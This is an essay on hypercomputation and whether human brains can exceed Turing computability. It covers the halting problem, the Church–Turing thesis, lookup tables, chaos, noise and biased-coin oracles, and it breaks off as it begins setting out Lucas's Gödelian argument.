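# Can the Human Brain Exceed Turing Computability? Hypercomputation and the Case for the Simpler Hypothesis

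## What would it mean for a brain to exceed Turing computability?

A Turing machine, described by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1936, is an idealised device that follows a finite list of rules, one step at a time, on an unlimited tape of symbols. An ordinary digital computer with enough time and memory can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and nothing more. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined mathematical problems, and people have argued ever since about whether human brains have the same limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that they do not, mainly on the basis of a theorem in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Others have suggested that brains might exceed the limit through continuous quantities in neurons or undiscovered physics. Many philosophers, physicists and computer scientists start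 from the hypothesis that some Turing machine could match whatever a brain does, and would abandon it only if the evidence required them to.

A brain that exceeded Turing computability would perform hypercomputation, meaning that it would reliably produce the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosophers Copeland and Shagrir (2019) trace the term "hypercomputer" to a 1999 article by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. The ideas behind it date from the 1930s and need care, because "no computer could do that" can express several claims of very different strength.

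### Machines, functions and numbers

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. For a given state and symbol read, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. When no rule applies, the machine stops, and whatever is on the tape is its output. If some rule always applies, the machine runs forever and gives no output.

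A Turing machine can test whether a row has an even number of marks using three rules. It begins at the left end in a state called EVEN. Under the first two rules, when it reads a mark, it erases it, moves right and switches from EVEN to ODD or from ODD to EVEN. Under the third rule, when it reads a blank in EVEN, it writes a single mark, moves right and enters a state that has no rules, so it stops. No rule covers a blank in ODD, so the machine also stops there, leaving the tape empty. A single mark therefore means "even" and an empty tape means "odd".

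A function here assigns one output to every input, where the inputs are whole numbers or finite strings of symbols. It is computable if some Turing machine can work out its output for every input in finitely many steps. A real number is computable if some Turing machine can print its digits in order, each after a finite wait, even though the printing never ends. Every fraction is computable, and so are π and e. The two definitions are closely related because the digits of a number define a function that takes *n* to the *n*th digit.

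A list of rules is a finite string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing used this fact to design a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other Turing machine and carries them out. Because every program is a finite string, one can also put all possible programs in a single numbered list.

No list can contain every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number. Suppose we list, in order, the programs that answer 0 or 1 for every whole number. Define a new function *g* so that *g*(*k*) is 1 if the *k*th program answers 0 on input *k*, and 0 if it answers 1. Then *g* differs from the *k*th program on input *k*, for every *k*, so no program computes it. (This definition does not give a program for *g*, because no program can determine which programs answer on every input.) The same argument applies to any list of yes-or-no functions, so these functions are uncountable.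 Since programs are countable, almost every function is uncomputable, in the sense of size that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the 1870s.

Taken alone, this is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those functions are infinite tables without any pattern. Ord observes in *Hypercomputation* that any given mathematical language has finite descriptions for only countably many infinite strings of digits, and the same is true of functions. It matters little that a program can't compute a function nobody can specify. The interesting cases are functions that have a short, clear definition but that no program can compute.

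### The halting problem

The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. The logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), though textbooks usually credit it to Turing. The proof that no Turing machine can solve it takes a few lines.

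Suppose that a machine H solves the halting problem. Given a program *p* and an input *x*, H outputs 1 if *p* halts on *x* and 0 if it does not. We can then use H to build a machine D that takes a program *p* and applies H to *p* with *p*'s own text as input. If H outputs 1, D loops forever. If H outputs 0, D halts. Now suppose D runs on its own program. If D halts, then H must have output 1, and so D loops. If D does not halt, then H must have output 0, and so D halts. Both cases are contradictions. Every step in building D from H is routine, so H cannot exist.

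A machine can always run *p* on *x* and wait, and if the program halts, the machine can correctly answer "yes". But no machine can correctly answer "no" in every case where the program never halts, since a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one or never. Logicians call such a problem semi-computable.

An undecidable problem is an infinite family of questions. For any single program, a trivial machine gives the right answer, either by always printing "halts" or by always printing "never halts", even if nobody knows which machine is right. Mathematicians often prove that a particular program never stops, and so does theorem-proving software. A person who settles one hard case by insight has therefore not yet exceeded Turing's limit. To do that, the person would have to be able to answer every question in the family.

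### Oracles and the levels above

In 1939 Turing considered machines with an extra component, an "oracle", that answers any question of some fixed uncomputable kind in a single step. He used them to study how uncomputable problems relate to one another, and did not explain how an oracle might work. A halting oracle would correctly determine whether any given program eventually stops. It could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by determining whether a program that searches for an exception and stops if it finds one ever halts. It would also determine whether any given formula is provable in first-order logic, a problem that Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church had independently shown in 1936 to be beyond any mechanical method.

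A Turing machine with a halting oracle has a limit of the same kind. The proof still works if "Turing machine" is replaced throughout with "Turing machine with a halting oracle", so no machine of this kind can decide which machines of this kind halt. A stronger oracle could decide this, but machines with that oracle would have their own undecidable halting problem.

Stephen Kleene's arithmetical hierarchy orders these levels by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" in the definitions of problems. Let *T*(*p*, *x*, *t*) mean that program *p* halts on input *x* within *t* steps. *T* is computable because we can run *p* on *x* for *t* steps and check whether it has halted.

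- "*p* halts on *x*" means that *there is* a *t* with *T*(*p*, *x*, *t*). This is the halting problem, on the lowest uncomputable level.
- "*p* never halts on *x*" means that *for all* *t*, *T*(*p*, *x*, *t*) is false. It is the mirror image of the halting problem and sits on the same level.
- "*p* halts on every input" means that *for all* *x* *there is* a *t* with *T*(*p*, *x*, *t*). This is one level up, and a halting oracle does not decide it.

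Each further alternation of "for all" and "there is" adds problems that cannot be solved at the level below, and there are infinitely many levels. Deciding every sentence of elementary arithmetic is harder than the problems at any one level, and uncountably many functions cannot be defined in arithmetic at all. "More than a Turing machine" can therefore mean many different amounts of power, so a theory that brains hypercompute has to specify which functions they compute.

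In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan argue that computability is always relative to a set of basic operations, that the set Turing chose in 1936 has no special standing, and that a machine with an oracle computes in the same sense as one without. One can accept this as a point about the word "compute" and still ask which basic operations nature makes available. Copeland and Sylvan find Turing persuasive about what an unaided human could calculate by rule, but they consider what a physically possible machine or organ could compute an open, empirical question.

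### The Church–Turing thesis concerns a clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations for a living, and Turing set out to analyse the clerk's work. Logicians call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything an idealised human clerk can calculate by such a method. The clerk is idealised only in having unlimited time, patience and paper.

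Turing's main argument starts from what the clerk can do. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols and can see only a limited number of squares at a glance. The next action depends on the symbols in view and the clerk's current "state of mind", of which only finitely many matter, and each elementary action changes at most one symbol. A Turing machine can imitate every such action in one or more steps. The thesis is also supported by the fact that Church and several others proposed quite different definitions of calculability that all turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and no one has produced an accepted counterexample. Turing nevertheless thought that every argument for the thesis ultimately rested on intuition, though some later logicians believe that a proof is possible. Gödel admired the analysis but objected that a mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing",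 so the number of its distinct states might grow without bound. His objection concerns minds in general and does not obviously apply to a clerk working by rote from fixed instructions.

The Church-Turing thesis is about as secure as a claim of this sort can be, but it implies nothing about what brains can do. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical method, meaning any method that a person could follow by rote. A brain is mechanical in a different sense, which is that it obeys physical laws. Arguing that a Turing machine can do anything a brain does because the brain is a mechanism confuses the two senses. Whether the physical laws that govern neurons involve only computable functions is a separate question.

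Copeland named this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest case in a 1951 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a finite network of idealised neurons can realise any behaviour that one can describe completely and unambiguously. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard digital computer with the right program could compute "any rule-governed input–output function". The halting function is a counterexample. It is as rule-governed as one could wish, since a one-line definition fixes every value, and no digital computer computes it. The slip is easy to make. Piccinini opened a 2006 reference work to find it in his own entry on artificial intelligence, and reported this with some astonishment in The Brains Blog's *Did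 I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*

Judson Webb argued in 1980 that the conditions in Turing's analysis of calculation hold for people generally. For example, a human being has finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many states of the environment. Piccinini replies that Turing's reason for these limits applies only to calculation, because a person who can't tell one state from another will lose track of the calculation. Outside calculation, the usual mathematical models of neurons allow uncountably many states, and only an argument from physics or biology could reduce that number.

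Daniel Dennett made a subtler argument in 1978. He argued that a theory of intelligence explains nothing if it leaves unexplained intelligence in its smallest parts. Those parts must therefore perform tasks that require no intelligence, which are exactly the tasks that the Church–Turing thesis covers. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures. But a theory may instead explain behaviour by components and their physical organisation, and a component can lack intelligence without carrying out a procedure. An oracle made of some strange material, for example, would be no more intelligent than a thermometer. Dennett's requirement therefore rules out hidden intelligence in the parts, but not uncomputable behaviour.

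The inference is fallacious, but its conclusion that brains do not go beyond Turing machines may still be true. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* leaves the question open. It says, in effect, that a Turing machine can simulate any organ that computable functions describe completely, provided the input is also computable, but that nobody knows whether a finished neuroscience will need noncomputable functions.

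Piccinini distinguishes between whether the brain computes and whether a Turing machine could simulate it, a distinction often missed in this debate. The brain might not compute anything, just as a stomach doesn't. That would refute the theory that computation explains thought, but it would not show that the brain exceeds Turing computability, because a program can simulate digestion. Here, a brain is Turing-equivalent if some Turing machine, with random bits if needed, could match its input-output behaviour to any accuracy that matters, however the brain produces that behaviour.

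### Three theses about the physical world

A claim about physics might settle the matter if the clerk's thesis cannot. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three such claims, all called the "physical Church–Turing thesis".

The total thesis, also called "super-bold", is the strongest: a universal Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system, to any chosen accuracy. The bold physical thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of it in 1985. Both theses include the qualification about accuracy because a continuous quantity can take uncomputable values, which a machine working in discrete symbols can approximate but not reproduce. The modest physical thesis covers only systems that compute, and holds that every function a physical system can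 be used to compute is Turing-computable.

The total thesis implies the bold one, and the bold thesis implies the modest one, but neither converse holds. A universal Turing machine, if a device with an endless tape counts as a physical system, is consistent with the bold thesis but violates the total one. It is easy to simulate step by step, as the bold thesis requires, but no general method can calculate whether it will ever halt, which is also a fact about its behaviour. If there were a natural process that no Turing machine could simulate and nobody could use as a calculator, the bold thesis would be false but the modest one could still be true. Copeland and Shagrir concluded in 2019 that no one knows whether any of the three holds in the actual universe.

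A brain could violate the total thesis without violating the other two. Consider an idealised brain that lives for ever in a simple environment, and ask whether it will ever think of the number seven. There may be no general method for answering questions like this, even if a computer could simulate the brain accurately from each moment to the next. The same is true of a laptop with unlimited memory. Undecidable questions about a system therefore don't show that the system has unusual powers, and a brain that violated only the total thesis would be Turing-equivalent in every sense that matters here.

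A brain that no Turing machine could match would violate the bold thesis. Strictly, so would any truly random process, which is why the definition of a Turing-equivalent brain lets the machine use random bits. A brain that hypercomputed would have to violate the modest thesis, which is much harder.

### What a hypercomputing brain would have to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists six of Piccinini's conditions for a physical process to be usable as a computation, without claiming that the list is complete. The right-hand column below applies each one to a person who is supposed to solve the halting problem.

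| Condition | For any device | For a brain that solves the halting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Readable inputs and outputs | Users can read both without error, which in practice means strings of distinct symbols | The person receives a program in writing and answers "halts" or "never halts" |
| Rule independent of the process | A fixed definition settles the right answer without reference to the device | The right answer depends on the program alone, whatever the person feels about it |
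| Repeatability | Users can run the process again and get the same result | The same program gets the same answer next week |
| Settability | The user chooses the input | The questioner picks the program, from the whole infinite range |
| Constructibility | The device can physically exist | Living tissue contains whatever does the extra work |
| Reliability | The device does not break down before it finishes | The answer comes before exhaustion, injury or death |

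The rule in the second row need not be computable. It can be the definition of halting, for example. The rule excludes devices whose own output defines what counts as correct. Someone who called out "yes" and "no" at random forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine generates, but the sequence would not answer any specified question. A process that fails any of the first four conditions is not useful as a computer, even if its output is uncomputable. A process that meets those four but fails either of the last two is a hypercomputer only in theory, and most published designs are still at this stage.

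A brain hypercomputes if it can compute a function that no Turing machine can. The function must be defined without mention of the brain, and the brain must give its value for any input a questioner chooses, in a finite time and again on request. Because the inputs are arbitrary, the claim that a brain hypercomputes has to be about an idealised brain. A life of eighty years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so an actual person answers finitely many questions, and a long enough table could hold all the answers. The idealisation is fair up to a point, because a Turing machine is also assumed to have unlimited tape and time, but it means the claim is about what a brain would do under conditions that no brain will ever meet.

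A brain could make mistakes and still exceed Turing computability. Ord allows a process to err as long as its users can make the chance of error as small as they like, and counts even a device that predicts the digits of certain uncomputable numbers with 51 per cent accuracy as a usable hypercomputer. If each attempt at a question is right with probability 0.51, independently of the other attempts, then the majority verdict of 50,000 attempts is wrong with a probability below 1 in 20,000, and more attempts reduce it further. Repetition does not help a brain that always fails on the same hard programs. A high score on easy programs is weak evidence of hypercomputation, since a computer can run each program for an hour, guess "never halts" if it is still running, and often be right.

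A brain could also exceed Turing computability in a weaker sense. Ord imagines a mineral whose rods all have the same length, an uncomputable number, in a world where measurements can be arbitrarily precise. No Turing machine could print the digits of that length. If nobody can specify the number except by pointing at a rod, then measuring one rod helps to predict the lengths of the others but solves no mathematical problem. A brain might similarly contain an uncomputable quantity that influences its choices but corresponds to no function that anyone could define in advance. Its owner would be no better at solving the halting problem than anyone else. A Turing machine imitating that person would eventually make a mistake, so the bold thesis would be false, but the modest thesis would be unaffected.

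## Can a Turing machine match the behaviour of a non-computable process?

Whether a Turing machine can match a non-computable process depends on what counts as a match. A Turing machine can reproduce any finite record of what a process did, even if the process obeys no computable rule. It can often approximate a process that depends on uncomputable quantities closely enough that the error is smaller than the noise. Given random bits, it can reproduce the statistics of most random processes. Turing argued in 1950 that a digital machine could answer questions so much like a continuous machine that a questioner could not tell them apart. If matching a finite record is enough, every brain is trivially Turing-equivalent, so the claim that brains are Turing-equivalent could turn out to be false only if a match has to cover more.

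### Finite records and lookup tables

Teuscher and Sipper (2002), in *Hypercomputation: Hype or Computation?*, imagine a recording of everything that entered and left a person's brain over a lifetime, and ask whether a universal Turing machine could then map the inputs to the outputs. It could for the recording itself, because a program can store the recording as a list, find the current moment in it and print what the person did next. If inputs and outputs together come to 10 million bits a second, a recording of eighty years takes up about 2.5 × 10^16 bits, or three petabytes, which would fit on about 160 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

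The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 10 million bits a second, because any finite rate over a finite life gives a finite list, and every finite list is computable. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour carries only about 10. At a billion bits a second, the recording would be a hundred times larger. At 10 bits a second, a lifetime of behaviour would take up about three gigabytes, which fits with their estimate, reported by Scientific American, that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive.

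A brain receives input all the time, whereas a Turing machine starts with its whole input on the tape. Teuscher and Sipper point out that this makes no difference over a finite life, because someone could write the entire stream of input on the tape beforehand. But Ord notes that a Turing machine could solve the halting problem if its surroundings fed it, digit by digit, an endless sequence that encodes which programs halt. The extra power would then lie in the surroundings, so a fair comparison gives the machine the same input as the brain.

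The argument from a recorded lifetime applies equally to any finite record, including one produced by a halting oracle. Suppose an oracle states whether each of a million programs halts. Its answers make up a million bits, and some program prints them. Ord describes how that program can even be short. Twenty bits are enough to encode how many of the million programs halt. A machine given this number can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, then correctly report that the rest never will. Nobody knows the right twenty bits, and the wait could be longer than the age of the universe, but the machine exists. We therefore cannot infer whether an oracle produced a finite record from the existence of a program that matches it.

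A contributor to *Can somebody explain this to me?*, an online discussion of hypercomputation, concludes that one would have to ask infinitely many questions to tell a real halting oracle from a rock with the answers written on it.

A fair test also has to cover inputs that never occurred. The program with the recorded lifetime has no output for the conversation that the person would have had after catching an earlier train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. The rock passes through four temperatures, and if we label them 0, 1, 0 and 1, its sequence matches that of a simple circuit that flips between two states. But if someone cools the rock to its first temperature in the evening, it may not warm to the second, so the labels fit only what happened that morning. Several philosophical accounts of computation therefore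 require a match to hold for what would have happened under other conditions too.

A bigger table can meet this requirement. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers two people in conversation and allows a generous 10^20 bits for one to judge that the other is conscious. He imagines a table of every possible conversation up to that length, with an entry for what the second person would say next at each point. Almost all of the table would be nonsense and it would not fit into the observable universe, but it would be finite, so the function from conversations to replies is computable. The same reasoning extends to a whole life. A recording of 2.5 × 10^16 bits has 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10^16 possible versions, a number with more than seven quadrillion digits, but a table that covers all of them is still finite. Aaronson concludes that if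 something fundamental prevents computers from passing for human in conversation, computability theory will not reveal it.

Penrose anticipated this problem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he grants that a computer might reproduce a mathematician's output by chance. He replies that the odds against this are enormous, and that it does not explain how anyone decides which mathematical statements are true. Aaronson objects that this reply replaces the original claim, that people can perform some task that computers cannot, with a claim about what goes on inside. Aaronson is right about finite conversations. But Penrose's complaint does point to a weakness of the table, since whoever fills it in must already know all the answers. A more interesting claim about brains would be that a program much smaller than the table gives the right replies.

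Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have attacked that claim instead, by speculating that any program able to hold a human conversation must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that nothing much better than the table exists. No computer in the observable universe could then simulate a brain, even though everything the brain computed would be computable. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this speculation and saw little hope of proving it with the mathematics of 2011. He credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a variant in which an efficient program exists but is too hard for anyone to find.

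### Uncomputable quantities, chaos and noise

Much of physics describes the world with real numbers, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. If the voltage across a neuron's membrane has an exact value, that value is very probably uncomputable. A Turing machine can't store it, but it can store the first ten digits or the first thousand. Whether this is enough depends on how small errors affect the process.

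Some processes shrink errors. Two pendulums that start at slightly different heights both come to rest at the bottom, and a simulation that starts with ten correct digits stays that accurate. Chaotic processes make errors grow. A simple example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. If an observer notes at each step only whether the number is below one half, the notes give the binary digits of the starting number, one per step. If the *n*th digit happens to record whether the *n*th program halts, this simple rule produces the solution to the halting problem.

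So a computable law can produce uncomputable behaviour from an uncomputable starting point. A machine that starts with only the first thousand digits of that starting point matches the behaviour for a thousand steps and then departs from it. For any finite number of steps, some computable starting point produces the same behaviour, but none does so for ever.

Now suppose that noise changes the number by up to a millionth, or about 2^−20, at every step. The noise scrambles the digits beyond the twentieth before they move to the front, so the observer never sees them intact. After about twenty steps, the observer sees amplified noise. A machine that starts with the first twenty digits and adds its own random noise produces the same kind of sequence. The exact sequence would differ, but it would also differ if the original process were run again from the same starting point with fresh noise.

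Turing (1950) remarks in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A weather simulation can't be expected to predict that avalanche, but it can be expected to produce avalanches of realistic sizes about as often as they occur on real mountains. Similarly, a simulated brain might follow a course that the real brain could have taken but didn't.

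Some mathematics supports this expectation. Computers round their numbers, so a simulation of a chaotic system soon departs from the course it was meant to follow. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) explains why its results can still be reliable. In some systems, every slightly inaccurate course stays close to a true course that began from a slightly different point. The true course is said to "shadow" the computed one. Time averages from the simulation are then close to those of a true course. *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) recounts a well-known result for the logistic map, which replaces *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*) at every step. With *r* = 3.8 and a start at 0.4, some true course stays within 10^−8 of the computed one for ten million steps.

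*Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007) reports that some chaotic systems lack the shadowing property, meaning that no true course stays near the computed one for long. Nobody has proved that anything as complicated as a brain has this property.

Even a system's typical behaviour can be uncomputable. An invariant measure describes a system's long-run behaviour by giving the share of time it spends in each region once it has settled down. *Dynamics and abstract computability* (2009) presents a system that follows a computable law but has no computable invariant measure, so no program could calculate its long-run statistics to arbitrary accuracy.

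*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) proves that adding small random noise to such systems makes their basic long-run statistics computable, for almost every noise level. According to *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019), any amount of noise is enough, because noise leaves only patterns of long-run behaviour that are well separated from one another. The theorems apply, roughly speaking, to systems whose states stay within bounds, and they assume that the noise follows a computable distribution. Experiments have to determine how much precision neurons keep despite their noise. But if anything like these theorems holds for brains, uncomputable detail finer than the noise makes no lasting difference to what a brain typically does.

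### Random processes and biased coins

An infinite sequence of fair coin flips is uncomputable with probability one. There are only countably many computable sequences, and each has probability zero, so together they have probability zero. Randomness therefore seems to be an easy way past Turing's limit, but Ord counts such output as a degenerate form of hypercomputation because nobody can use it.

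In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues asked whether a machine with a random element could do anything that a deterministic machine could not. Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone (2024), in *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes*, describe the 1956 machine as an ordinary one attached to a device that prints 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently each time. The machine counts as producing an item if the item appears in its output with a probability above one half. De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues found that if *p* is a computable number, a deterministic machine can list any set that the machine with the random device can list.

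Ord and Kieu's *Using biased coins as oracles* gives a short version of the proof for functions. A deterministic machine follows every possible pattern of coin flips in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability of each output. Suppose a randomised program flips a fair coin twice and prints 7 unless both flips are tails. The deterministic machine follows four branches, each with a probability of one quarter. Once three have ended in 7, the total for 7 is three quarters, so the machine prints 7 and stops. This procedure always finds the right value if the randomised program gives that value with a probability above one half for every input. The same method works for any coin whose bias a program can calculate.

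Rumyantsev and Shen (2013), in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, prove a related result about endless output. If a randomised machine has any positive chance of printing a particular infinite sequence, that sequence is computable. Suppose the chance is 0.3. The probabilities of longer and longer opening segments of the sequence fall towards 0.3, so some opening segment has a probability below 0.4. From there on, the two possible continuations at each step have a combined probability below 0.4, and the right one has at least 0.3, so only the right one can exceed 0.2. A deterministic machine given this opening segment can therefore find each next digit by simulating more and more coin flips until the probability of one continuation is seen to exceed 0.2.

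Randomness does help with a looser kind of task, where any output with a certain property will do. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) treats such tasks separately and notes that people sometimes read the 1956 theorem as ruling out more than it does. In an example Rumyantsev and Shen credit to N. V. Petri, the task is to produce a list of numbers so large in places that no computable function stays above all of them. A deterministic machine can't do this, because its list would itself be a computable function, but a machine that flips coins has a positive chance of success.

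They show how the machine can outdo a single program that might not answer every input. The machine picks a random number *k* from 0 to 99. It then runs the program on one input after another, printing zeros while it waits for each answer. After *k* answers it stops printing, waits for the next answer and prints a larger number. If the program fails on an earlier input, the machine prints zeros for ever. This is acceptable because a program that doesn't answer every input sets no bound. The machine gets stuck only if the program first fails exactly at the chosen point, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100. To outdo all programs at once, the machine runs this procedure against many programs in parallel.

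A brain with random events might therefore do something that no deterministic machine can. A Turing machine with random bits could do it too, which is another reason for the definition of a Turing-equivalent brain to allow the machine random bits.

The condition that the bias be computable is essential. Ord and Kieu consider a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number *p*, with binary digits that record which programs halt. Tossing the coin many times gives an estimate of *p*, and a good enough estimate reveals the digits. The variance of the proportion of heads in *n* tosses is at most 1/(4*n*), so by Chebyshev's inequality, 2^(*j*+2*k*−2) tosses bring the estimate within 2^−*k* of *p*, with a chance of error of at most 2^−*j*. A machine with this coin can therefore solve the halting problem with as much confidence as its user likes. When the digits contain a long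 run of 0s or 1s, a tiny error in the estimate could change many digits at once, so their method keeps tossing until the run has ended.

Getting digits from the coin is extremely slow. For an accuracy of ten binary digits and a chance of error below one in a thousand, *j* and *k* are both 10, and the formula requires 2^28 tosses, or about 268 million. At a thousand tosses a second, this takes three days. Twenty digits require 2^48 tosses, which would take almost 9,000 years at the same speed. A sharper inequality would lower these totals, but each extra digit would still require four times as many tosses.

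Ord and Kieu point out that a coin's bias, if picked at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1, would be uncomputable with probability one. They think that making every natural bias computable would require a separate physical principle. But a randomly picked bias wouldn't solve any problem that anyone has posed. To solve the halting problem with a coin, someone would have to give it exactly the right bias. Ord and Kieu consider doing this with quantum systems, and conclude that controlling everything that affects the bias is probably impossible.

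Suppose nevertheless that some random event in a brain had the halting sequence as its bias and occurred a thousand times a second. Over eighty years it would occur about 2.5 × 10^12 times, which by the formula is enough for sixteen binary digits. A Turing machine could store those. If it stored forty digits and used them as the bias of a simulated coin, nobody could distinguish the coin from the brain event in a lifetime of tossing. Their biases would differ by about one part in a trillion, and chance alone would shift the proportion of heads by hundreds of thousands of times that much. The uncomputable bias gives the brain more power than a Turing machine only if the tossing can go on without limit.

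### Turing's reply to the argument from continuity

Turing combined approximation with randomness in his 1950 paper. He considered the objection that a digital machine can't be expected to mimic a nervous system, because a nervous system isn't a "discrete-state machine", one that jumps from one definite state to another. On this view, a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

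Turing accepted that the two kinds of machine differ, but denied that an interrogator could take advantage of the difference in his "imitation game". He had proposed this game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To answer the objection, Turing replaced the person with a differential analyser, a simpler system. This was an analog calculating machine, which represented numbers by continuous quantities, and some models typed out their answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a differential analyser would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for the value of π, for example, it could choose at random among five values.

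| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406, close to the true value of about 3.1416, and typically miss it by a little under 0.01, as a slightly inaccurate instrument might. Turing thought that an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The digital machine may not even need real randomness. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing observes that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the successive digits of π looks much the same.

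Turing's reply is a good answer to the objection as it stood, which relied on continuity alone. He also noted that, strictly speaking, there are no discrete-state machines, because everything moves continuously, and that treating a switch as simply on or off is a convenient fiction. If continuity alone prevented digital imitation, one digital computer could not reliably imitate another.

Turing's example is easy because π and the five probabilities are all computable. For the imitation to work in general, some program would have to produce the right table of probabilities for every question. Suppose the analog machine could say whether any given program halts, and was right nine times out of ten on every program. To imitate it, the digital machine would have to assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, so it would have to determine which answer was correct, and adding random errors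 to its output would not help with that. Turing's reply works when the analog machine is a noisy version of something computable, but whether brains are like that is the point in dispute.

### Finite brains

A real brain is in one respect weaker than a Turing machine, because it has no unlimited tape. If it can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, it is a finite automaton. Turing cited estimates that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits. A deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states. Without input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^*n* steps, and if it returns, it repeats forever. Someone who knew how it worked and could wait that long could always determine whether it halts.

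Finite automata cannot do some tasks that are easy for a Turing machine, such as checking whether a row of *a*s, however long, is followed by equally many *b*s. A long enough row exceeds any fixed memory. A person without paper has the same difficulty. With unlimited paper, time and patience, a person can carry out any program, like the clerk in Turing's 1936 analysis.

Calling an actual brain "Turing-equivalent" is a little misleading, because the term means only that the brain can do no more than a Turing machine, though it may do less. An actual brain trivially meets this limit, since a lookup table could reproduce everything it does in its lifetime. The claim is therefore worth arguing about only for an idealised brain with as much paper, time and good health as the task requires. The claim should also require a program of reasonable size that would respond correctly to inputs the brain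 never received, and would keep doing so if the brain lived longer.

*Can somebody explain this to me?* points out that if the brain's finite memory rules out hypercomputation, it rules out Turing machines too. Kieu, in *Finiteness of the universe and computation beyond Turing computability*, calls it a misconception that a finite universe would rule out all hypercomputation. The halting problem and the halting oracle both assume unlimited time and memory, so anyone who insists on finite resources has to give up both. The disagreement is about which idealisation best describes brains. A laptop is a finite automaton, but it is better understood as a Turing machine with limited memory. Similarly, someone who thinks that brains hypercompute believes that a brain is best understood as a device more powerful than a Turing machine, but with a finite lifespan.

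No Turing machine could fully match a device that correctly answered every halting question, if the device stayed accurate despite its own noise. A table could cover any finite set of questions, but not all of them. Approximation would not help, because there is no answer between "halts" and "does not halt". Random bits with a computable bias would not help either, and no program could supply the probabilities needed for an imitation like Turing's. A brain with uncomputable voltages, chaotic dynamics and random events could still be unable to hypercompute, though Lucas and Penrose believe that human mathematicians can.

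## Does Gödel's theorem show that human minds outrun machines?

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a program can check whether any given string of symbols is a proof. A program can therefore list the system's theorems, by going through all possible strings and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the theorem, every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption.)

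Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs in a system F into statements about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G(F), which states in effect that no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F. If F proved G(F), some number would code that proof. F could verify this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). Since that is what G(F) states, G(F) is true.

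The condition that F is consistent is easy to overlook. The reasoning of the last paragraph can be formalized in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it can't do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Whether F is consistent is also a question about halting, because a program that searches F's theorems for a contradiction, and stops when it finds one, runs forever exactly when F is consistent.

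### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the theorem that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. The argument has five steps:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
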